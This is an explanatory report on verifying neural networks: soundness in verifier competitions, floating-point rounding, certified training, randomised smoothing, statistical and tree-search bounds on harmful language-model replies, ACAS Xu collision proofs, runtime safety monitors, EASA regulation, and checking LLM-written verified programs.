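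Two problem sets test soundness more directly. One consists of networks built from logical formulas, half of which can be made true by some choice of truth values, so the organisers know every answer in advance. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on this set. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, more than any other tool, but also made its only error there. The penalty for that error put it behind Vibecheck, which found 39 and made no errors. CORA found none but made no false claims, as a sound verifier should when it cannot find an answer.

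Rounding in computer arithmetic makes counterexamples harder to check, so in earlier years the organisers allowed small violations of the stated limits. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the claim is that its output never exceeds 1 when its input is at most 1. The claim is true, but with a tolerance an input of 1.00001 would have counted as a counterexample. One verifier could then report that the claim holds and another that it fails, and both would be right under the rules.

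Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any claimed proof. If the output breaks it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a verifier that reported a proof. This seems a sensible compromise, although a borderline case could still give a different result on another machine.

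### Real numbers and rounded ones

Rounding inside the verifier can invalidate a proof, because a limit computed as 2.4999 may really be 2.5001. Verifiers can prevent this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates this way, which was somewhat slower.

Rounding also happens in the network itself, but most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates do not apply to a deployed network that uses 32-bit numbers.

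Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example with SoftSign, a common replacement for sigmoids, which are S-shaped functions that take more computation:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

With real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. With 32-bit numbers it can:

| x | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286… | 0.93749994… |

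For the second input, the computer first adds 1 and gets 16.00000286, which the 32-bit format cannot store. It rounds this up to 16.00000381. Dividing by this slightly larger number makes the result too small.

The drop is only about 0.00000006, but it contradicts the claim that SoftSign never decreases. In a large network, such errors can build up and depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Two machines can therefore get different outputs from the same weights. According to Manino and colleagues, the differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce. A property that holds with a wide margin should be safer than one that barely holds, but someone still has to show that the margin exceeds the rounding error.

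One option is to verify the network's code with tools made for ordinary programs, which already account for rounding in computer arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for each piece in advance because they had built the property into it, found a counterexample, or tried every possible input. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the pieces and a wrong one on 3 percent, so about one in five of the verdicts they did give was wrong.

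The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for standard mathematical functions, but supplying the code for those functions barely helped. Results improved after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of the test set in 2023, which suggests that the problem was partly a lack of attention. In 2026, engineers still have to choose between verifiers that handle millions of parameters but mostly ignore rounding and verifiers that model rounding but struggle with more than one layer.

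### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the user usually has to trust that the verifier is correct. The seL4 project's proof was easier to trust because Isabelle checked it.

A network verifier can similarly record a proof for a checker to confirm. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the claim was that y never exceeds 2.5, and the proof had three cases. In the last case, y = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1, so the verifier only needs to record "multiply x₁ ≤ 1 by 2". The checker does the multiplication, gets y ≤ 2, and confirms that this case contains no counterexample. It must also confirm that the three cases cover every input. The checker can use exact fractions, so its arithmetic never rounds.

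Such a checker can be much shorter than the verifier, and people could inspect it closely or prove it correct. They would then need to worry less about who or what wrote the verifier, which matters for a tool like Vibecheck. The main drawback is that the proofs can be long. Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits for one property of the small ACAS Xu networks, and a written proof has to account for every case.

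Ladner and colleagues cite work on proofs of this kind from 2022 onwards, including a project by NeuralSAT's developers. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but its organisers name requiring them as a longer-term goal. Checking a proof would expose errors caused by the verifier's bugs or rounding. The proof would still be about the network as the file describes it, so engineers would have to deal separately with rounding on the machine that runs the network.

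## What can training and sampling guarantee when proof is too costly?

The verifiers described so far take the trained network as given. When verification takes too long, engineers can instead train a network to be easier to verify, or accept a weaker claim based on random samples.

### Putting the bounds into the training

Ordinary training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on its examples. Certified training calculates an upper limit on the loss anywhere in a region around each example, and reduces that limit.

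Suppose an image has only two brightness values, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, and a network classifies it correctly if its margin is positive. Network A computes the margin as 4x₁ − 5x₂, which is 0.7, and network B computes it as x₁ − 0.5, which is 0.3. A would score better in ordinary training on this example because its margin is larger. If each value can change by up to 0.1, the interval rule in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the margin can fall by 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A's margin could fall by 0.9, to −0.2, while B's could fall only to 0.2, so B would score better in certified training. But B ignores x₂, which may be useful for classifying other images, so robustness can reduce accuracy.

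In a large network, nobody can calculate the worst loss in a region exactly. An attack that searches the region gives a value that may be too low, and bound propagation gives one that may be too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a leading method, MTL-IBP, that mixes the two:

loss = α × (limit from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

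A larger α generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet they currently give the best results in training. One likely reason is that training can shape the weights to suit the bounds it uses.

After training, engineers still run a verifier. Ladner and colleagues report results for six MTL-IBP networks, each tested on 10,000 photographs using the verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs on which the network is correct and the verifier proves it robust.

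| Photographs and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

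Certified training lowers accuracy considerably. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reports 95.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a standard network without certified training. The networks trained for ε = 2/255 are 10 to 12 points less accurate, and those trained for 8/255 about 38 points less. The networks have different designs, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Verification is also still slow. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took more than 800 hours. The timeouts also leave some comparisons unsettled. The first network in the table is robust on between 66.04 and 72.62 percent of the photographs, depending on how many of its 658 undecided cases are robust. The wide version is robust on between 60.28 and 74.61 percent, so it could be the more robust of the two.

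Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on results on the test photographs, which inflates the published figures. When Kaulen's team chose settings using separate photographs, the results were always worse. The team also found only marginal progress at larger values of ε since interval training began.

Another approach is to build the network so that a small change to its input cannot change its output much. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Many of these layers only rotate or reflect a list of numbers. If the margin is 0.6 and can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance, no change to the input smaller than 0.6 can alter the answer. Calculating this takes a single run of the network.

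Hu and colleagues scaled the design to 2 billion parameters, so size need not prevent a proof if engineers choose the structure with the proof in mind, much as Dijkstra asked programmers to do. But on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their largest network classifies only 41.0 percent correctly, compared with 88.6 percent for an ordinary network in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Their network is provably robust to changes of length up to 1 on 22.4 percent of the photographs.

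### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary network into a more stable classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common answer. It draws the noise for each brightness value independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Let pA be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the smoothed answer cannot change if the image moves by less than

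r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

which is the form given by Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case. Among all networks that answer A with probability pA, the one whose probability of A falls most when the image moves a distance d has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z, so no other network's can fall further. The runner-up's probability can rise at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). In the example, both bounds reach 0.5 at d = 1.16, so A stays ahead at any shorter distance.

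The argument uses only the two probabilities, so it works for a network of any size, even if nobody can see its weights. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, whose vote shares cannot change suddenly, and not the network inside it. It is therefore consistent with the earlier result that queries alone can never prove a property of a model.

Adding more noise increases the radius only if the network still classifies the noisy images reliably. At σ = 1 and pA = 0.99, the radius would be 2.33. If the extra noise lowered pA to 0.8 and raised pB to 0.2, the radius would be 0.84, smaller than the radius at σ = 0.5.

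The formula needs the true probabilities, but engineers can only estimate them from a sample of noisy copies, so they use a lower limit for pA that holds with a stated confidence. Using this limit caps the radius, however robust the classifier is. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the 99.9 percent lower limit for pA is 0.99931, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.60, the maximum for that number of copies. With 100,000 copies, the cap rises only to about 1.91.

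The 2019 method is now a baseline. Newer systems use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise before classification. DensePure, one such system from 2022, has the best ImageNet results in a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). It certifies 67.0 percent of images at radius 1 and 42.2 percent at radius 2. At radius 1, that is three times as many as LipNeXt certifies, but DensePure's guarantee is only statistical. Lei and colleagues report that DensePure can take 52 minutes to certify one image.

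Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation required. Lei and colleagues train a single network to handle noisy images directly. It certifies 5.3 percent more images on average than the diffusion method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. Even the original method needs a lot of computation, because it uses up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

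Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a different amount of noise for each image. The choice must stay the same when the image changes slightly, so they use a second smoothed classifier to make it. Either certificate could be wrong, so they divide the permitted 0.1 percent chance of error between the two. On ImageNet they certify 48.0 percent of images at radius 1, compared with 41.0 percent for an earlier method of this kind, but at radius 2 they certify only 17.0 percent, and the earlier method certifies 25.2 percent. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, so a machine has checked the theorem, but the probabilities that go into it are still estimates.

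### Counting harmful replies

Sampling can also limit how often a language model gives a harmful reply. A tester sends the same prompt n times and counts the replies that a judge marks as harmful. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians have used since 1934, then gives a lower and an upper limit for the true rate. If none of the replies is harmful, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

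1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true rate.

If a tester samples 10,000 replies and all are harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies at 99 percent confidence (α = 0.01) is about 0.053 percent. If the true rate were that high, the chance of seeing no harmful reply in 10,000 would be only 0.5 percent. A rate of 0.053 percent would still mean 530 harmful replies per million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about 5.3 million replies, all harmless.

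### A lower limit without luck

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed lower limit. They treat all possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model gives the probability of that token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path.

Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.1, and the next token then makes the reply harmful with probability 0.02. Under their definition, a harmful beginning stays harmful however the reply continues, so the harm rate is at least 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. If a search finds another harmful branch whose probability is 0.0001, this lower limit rises to 0.0021. The true rate can't be lower than that, but it could be higher if unsearched parts of the tree also contain harmful replies.

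The full tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues guide the search by comparing the model's average internal values for 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies. They then explore branches that are fairly probable and whose internal values point towards the harmful group. If this guide is poor, the search finds less harm, but the lower limit is still correct.

They ran seven experiments on three models. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, or roughly 10 to 100 replies for sampling. The table shows results from five of the experiments, with the model restricted to its ten most likely tokens at each step. Raising the temperature setting makes the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens.

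| Request and model | Temperature | Lower limit from sampling (95% confidence) | Certain lower limit from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an explosive, Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Making an explosive, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 0 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Robbing a bank, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Robbing a bank, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.024 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Breaking into Wi-Fi, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.0058 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

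In the first three rows, the tree search proves that harmful replies are possible even though sampling finds none. Developers can also use the harmful replies the search finds to retrain the model. But a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ is about one reply in 40 trillion, which hardly matters in practice.

In the last two rows, harm is common enough for ordinary sampling to find, and sampling gives a lower limit millions of times higher than the tree search does. The harm is probably spread over a vast number of different replies, each very improbable. Sampling estimates their combined probability, while the tree search has to add them up one by one.

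The certainty also applies only to harm as the judge defines it. Most of the experiments defined harm by a list of forbidden words. In one, a reply counted as harmful because it named a common networking tool, even though it also warned that hacking was illegal.

A positive lower limit proves that a model can give a reply the judge calls harmful. If the lower limit is zero, the search may have missed the harmful branches, so showing that a model is safe requires an upper limit. Subtracting the total probability of the complete harmless replies in the same tree from 1 gives a guaranteed upper limit. But if each token in a 128-token reply has probability 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of only about 0.0000014, and the search would have to find hundreds of thousands of such replies to bring the upper limit much below 1.

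### When the inputs change or an adversary chooses them

Training and sampling methods support claims that a property holds for every input in a region, that it holds with a stated confidence, or that it holds on average over a distribution of inputs.

If a verifier proves that a network gives the right answer everywhere in a region, an adversary cannot find a bad input there. But a change that few people would notice can move an image outside the region. If an image has 150,528 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, raising every value by 1/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.52, which puts it outside a region of radius 1 around the original. Changing a single value almost from black to white would leave it inside.

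A claim with 99.9 percent confidence can be wrong because the sample was unlucky. If each of 50,000 images has a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong certificate, about 50 will have one. An adversary who requests enough certificates will probably get a wrong one. An adversary who can predict the noise can do more damage, because the proof assumes that the noise does not depend on the image.

The confidence also depends on using the formula exactly as its proof requires. If a system filters the network's answers before counting them, the ordinary formula can give too large a radius. Suppose a filter discards 99 percent of the answers, and of the rest, 99 percent are A and 1 percent are B. Using 0.99 and 0.01 with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. But before filtering, the network answers A with probability 0.0099 and B with probability 0.0001, which guarantees a radius of only 0.35.

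For language models, the Clopper-Pearson limit and the tree's lower limit each apply to only one prompt and one set of settings, so changing a word of the prompt or raising the temperature requires a new calculation.

A tester can cover many prompts by drawing them at random from what users send, but the result then limits only the average harm rate across those prompts. Suppose 10,000 such prompts produce no harmful reply. The same 0.053 percent limit applies, but one prompt in 5,000 could still produce a harmful reply every time. An adversary who finds such a prompt can keep sending it. Even without an adversary, the limit can fail if users start sending different prompts. If the prompts that always produce harmful replies grow to one in 50, the harm rate rises to 2 percent.

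Certified accuracy combines proofs about the regions around individual inputs with an average over many inputs. For the first network in the earlier table, the verifier proved robustness around 6,604 of the 10,000 test photographs. Expecting 66 percent of future photographs to be certifiable assumes that they will resemble the test set.

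## Can a machine controlled by a neural network be proved safe?

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer and stops, a network that steers an aircraft runs again every second, and each answer changes the situation for the next one. A safety proof here must therefore cover the network, the physical system it controls, and what happens over many decisions in a row.

### ACAS Xu: from one decision to a whole encounter

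ACAS Xu is meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft electronics, while 45 networks that approximate them need about 3 megabytes. The system gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It chooses which network to run based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will reach the same altitude.

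Each proof that Katz and colleagues obtained with Reluplex concerns a single piece of advice. One shows, for example, that the network never outputs "clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated each second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would satisfy this property, but an aircraft following its advice would fly almost straight into the other one.

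Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters, which required adding a model of how the aircraft move. They made assumptions that favour the system, namely that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice at once, and the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter is unsafe if the two come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart, outside the system's range.

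Their program works backwards from the collisions. It takes a small group of collision states, computes where both aircraft were one second earlier under each possible piece of advice, and keeps only the states in which the networks would have given that advice. It repeats this until it either reaches a permitted starting position or has no earlier states left, which means that nothing leads to the collision. To find out what the networks would advise, the program rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid and runs the networks on the grid points. This works for networks of any size or design, but the proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs the same way.

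The program had 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check. It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different inputs.

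Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, simulations produced an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. With the aircraft approaching each other's altitude, the rate was about one in 21 million. In 150 million of these latter encounters, no collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

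Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for protected aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say one could extend the analysis to continuous time.

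The collisions they found are stronger evidence than the proof. The proof assumes perfect sensors and a predictable intruder, so a system that passes might still fail in real air traffic. The collisions happened under the same assumptions, and a system that fails even then is unlikely to be safe in harder conditions. These networks came from an early prototype, though, so the collisions don't show that later versions are unsafe.

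### Following every possible path

Reachability analysis usually works forwards. *Closing the Loop* describes the controlled system by a rule for its next state:

x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)δ.

Here x is the current state, F describes how the system moves by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B describes how that output affects the state, ε is a small disturbance such as wind, and δ is the time step. The verifier starts with a set that contains every permitted starting state, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the set may also include states the system can't reach.

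Extra states in one set produce more extra states in the next, so the error can grow very fast. Suppose x′ = x + u, the network always outputs u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. The true range halves at every step, and after ten steps x is within 0.001 of zero. A verifier that records only the separate ranges of x and u omits the fact that they always have opposite signs, the same mistake that caused the false alarm about x − x. In the first step it adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. It repeats the mistake at every step, and after ten steps its range extends to about 58 in each direction.

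A second error, which researchers call the wrapping error, comes from the shape of the sets. Suppose a square of possible positions turns by 45 degrees at each step. If the verifier can store only upright boxes, at each step it must draw a new box around the tilted one, and the new box is about 1.4 times as wide. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

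*Closing the Loop* reduces the first error by treating the repeated steps as one long computation. Its verifier, CLIPPER, carries linear formulas in terms of the starting state from step to step, much as CROWN carries them through layers, so it can track how x and u are related. It can split the set of states at later steps as well as at the start. With the same number of cases, splitting later states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems.

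The paper compares six tools on 12 standard problems. Eight of these have a specification that really holds, and CLIPPER proved six of them. CORA, another leading tool, uses shapes that can rotate. The table shows six of the eight:

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
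| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |

None of the six tools could prove the last two. The docking problem has only four variables, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The successful proofs also apply to simplified motion, in which the system jumps from one time step to the next.

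A proof that a machine is safe for 50 steps doesn't show that it is safe at the 51st. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that such time-limited guarantees typically cover only seconds, while a cruise control has to be safe for the whole trip, however long it is.

### Proofs without a time limit

To remove the time limit, engineers look for a property that every step preserves. Let x measure how far a machine is from where it should be, and suppose that

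x′ = 0.8x + u.

If a verifier proves that the network always keeps |u| ≤ 0.1|x|, then |x′| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.1|x| = 0.9|x|. The distance shrinks by at least a tenth at each step, so a machine that starts 10 units away is less than 1 unit away after 22 steps. The verifier only has to prove the bound for one step, and induction extends it to all later steps. A quantity that keeps falling like this, such as |x|, is called a Lyapunov function, and it proves that the system is stable.

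This condition requires u to be exactly 0 when x is 0, so a trained network may well fail it narrowly. Suppose the verifier can prove only that |u| ≤ 0.1|x| + 0.01. Then |x′| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.01, and the machine ends up within about 0.1 of its target, which may be good enough.

If engineers only need to keep |x| from exceeding 10, they can prove a weaker property. Whenever |x| ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 2, the next value of x has magnitude at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10, so x never leaves the range. A barrier certificate is a function that marks the edge of such a region. It is zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step can take it from zero or less to a positive value. In this example, |x| − 10 is a barrier certificate. Astrée uses the same idea when it searches for an interval that a variable cannot leave on another pass of a loop.

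Both proofs depend on the number 0.8, which describes the machine and not the network. If wear raised it to 0.95, the condition |u| ≤ 0.1|x| would allow x to grow by 5 percent at every step. The value 0.8 is an environment assumption, and no analysis of the network can check it.

For a real machine, the hard part is finding the function. One approach is to train a second network to act as the certificate and then verify it. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set that applies this approach to a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. It keeps the problem manageable by replacing the laws of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to that network rather than to the laws themselves.

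Teuber and colleagues instead start from what control engineers have already proved. For example, a car that is closing on the car ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to remove the difference in speed. Suppose the gap is 21 metres and the controller decides once a second. If the car holds its speed, the gap after one second is 11 metres and it can still brake in time. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gap falls to 10 metres and the closing speed rises to 12 metres per second, so it would need 14.4 metres. The rule "choose only actions after which braking still works" therefore allows the car to hold its speed but not to accelerate.

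A set of permitted actions like this is called a control envelope. Engineers use a proof assistant to prove once that any controller staying inside the envelope avoids a crash on a trip of any length. A network verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses a permitted action. The guarantee holds only if the car ahead keeps a constant speed, as the model assumes.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that give vertical advice, such as "do not climb", in a simplified collision-avoidance system. Earlier research had produced proofs and counterexamples for such networks in special cases, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reported proofs for both a vertical and a horizontal system. Teuber and colleagues excluded "clear of conflict" advice and assumed that the intruding aircraft was in level flight. They proved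 two of the eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found counterexamples for the other six. In one counterexample, the system told the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collided six seconds later. The two networks proved safe under these assumptions also failed when the intruder was climbing or descending.

Each network had 270 ReLUs. According to Teuber and colleagues, related methods for proving safety without a time limit had not handled more than 30 neurons in similar settings. Their method still needs an envelope that has already been proved safe, and many machines don't have one.

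### A backup that takes over

An envelope is also useful when nobody can prove anything about the network. A monitor in the car's computer can check each action before the car takes it, and brake fully if the envelope does not permit it. The network can then be any size, because the proof covers only the monitor, the brakes and the model of the road. Teuber and colleagues describe an existing tool, ModelPlex, that derives the monitor's formula from the verified model.

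The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system applies this idea to a human pilot. If its computer predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns a related technique on a research version of the same jet. The technique uses control barrier functions, which are barrier certificates for choosing safe commands. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) pairs collision-avoidance networks with lookup tables, whose entries engineers can check one at a time.

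Any such design needs a safe action to fall back on, such as stopping a car. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Bak and Tran point out that ACAS Xu can clearly be unsafe if the intruder is faster and manoeuvres to cause a collision. In that case, a monitor could detect the danger perfectly and still have no safe action to switch to.

The monitor must also detect danger while the safe action still works. In the car example, it has to reject the acceleration at a gap of 21 metres, when the situation still looks harmless. If the distance sensor can read 3 metres too high, the monitor must act 3 metres earlier. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it must act another 5 metres earlier at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. If these margins add up, the backup may take over so often that the network is of little use.

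### When the controller sees through a camera

In the proofs above, the controller receives numbers such as distance and speed. A controller that uses a camera receives an image instead, and each of its decisions changes the next image. To follow the system over time, a verifier needs a formula for the image the camera would produce from every position, in all lighting and weather.

In the competition's taxiing problem, a neural network steers an aircraft to keep it near the centre line of a taxiway. A generative network replaces the camera and produces an image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two range from −0.8 to 0.8 and represent everything else that might change in the scene. The steering network takes the image as input. Together, the two networks form a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle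 much more easily than one with an input for every pixel.

Each question in the set is whether the steering command stays close to a simple linear rule in one region of these inputs. An engineer could then use the linear rules, with their proved error limits, to calculate how the aircraft could move over time.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It leaves out snow, a fresh oil stain or a parked truck if the generator never learned to produce them. Even in ordinary scenes, a real photograph will differ slightly from every generated image, and that difference may be enough to change the network's output. If someone could prove that every real image lies within some distance of a generated one, and that the steering command changes only slowly with the image, the proof would also cover real images, with a wider error limit. A verifier can try to prove the second condition,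 but engineers can only support the first with samples because it is a claim about the world.

A backup controller doesn't remove this problem if its monitor relies on the same camera. A monitor that gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation is more likely to detect that the camera network is wrong.

### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied formal proof as evidence for certifying learned systems. Its main report on the subject, written with Collins Aerospace, is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023). In slides on the project, Cofer (2023) describes formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of important certification objectives, meaning that a manufacturer might use formal methods to show that it meets those objectives.

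The example was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. In a problem set for the 2022 verification competition, Collins had already listed properties that engineers might want to prove about such networks. For instance, the estimate should stay stable when a few sensor readings change by 5 to 40 percent, and should fall within a stated range for certain inputs. These are properties of a single run, and an error in the estimate is usually less urgent than an error in steering. According to EASA's summary of the project, formal tools need further development before they can scale to machine-learning applications. A follow-up project tested methods on three harder cases, which EASA lists as speech recognition for air traffic control, ACAS Xu and visual inspection of aircraft.

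On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, which cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA included systems that act with little or no human intervention, which it calls Level 3, in a guidance paper it proposed in June 2026. A collision-avoidance network that steered a drone without supervision would probably be Level 3, so the first proposal would not be enough to approve it.

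EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. It wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including requirements, representative data, robustness testing and monitoring in service. Riskier uses need more evidence. Its paper doesn't mention formal methods. This approach relies heavily on data, and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) develops a way to check whether the test encounters match the conditions in which a system will fly.

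EASA therefore seems willing to accept proofs as part of the evidence, but does not generally require them. That is reasonable while the tools cannot handle a 12-variable quadrotor, though the ACAS Xu collisions show how much a large set of simulations can miss. The US Federal Aviation Administration is instead learning from individual applications before it writes broader standards.

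## Can we verify what an AI system writes instead of the system?

Nobody can yet verify a whole large language model with the methods described so far, but some of what a model writes is much easier to verify. A program that a model writes has an exact meaning, just like one that a person writes. Engineers can ask the model for a proof along with the program and run the program only if the proof passes a check, so they don't need to prove anything about the model.

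### Hard to find, easy to check

Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Factoring shows the same difference. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes 24 divisions by trying the primes in order, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether or not the source of the answer is trustworthy.

A proof assistant such as Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The kernel should reject any proof with a false step, so a language model can guess, take wrong turns and misinterpret the problem while searching for a proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify an operating-system kernel and counted not having to read the proofs as a benefit.

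### From a specification to a checked program

Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for having a language model write a verified program from a formal specification. One task in their benchmark is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of bits with the ones first, so [0, 1, 1] means 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The specification defines the value of a list by two rules:

value(empty list) = 0
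value(x followed by rest) = x + 2 × value(rest)

It then requires that if u and v contain only 0s and 1s, so does add(u, v), and

value(add(u, v)) = value(u) + value(v).

The model receives this text and has to supply the program and the proof. One suitable program works column by column, as children do with decimals, and passes on a carry c:

```
addc(u, v, c):
    if u and v are both empty: return [c]
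    x, y = first bits of u and v (0 if that list is empty)
    s = x + y + c
    return (s mod 2) followed by addc(rest of u, rest of v, s div 2)

add(u, v) = addc(u, v, 0)
```

For 3 + 1, the inputs are [1, 1] and [1], and the program returns [0, 0, 1], which is 4.

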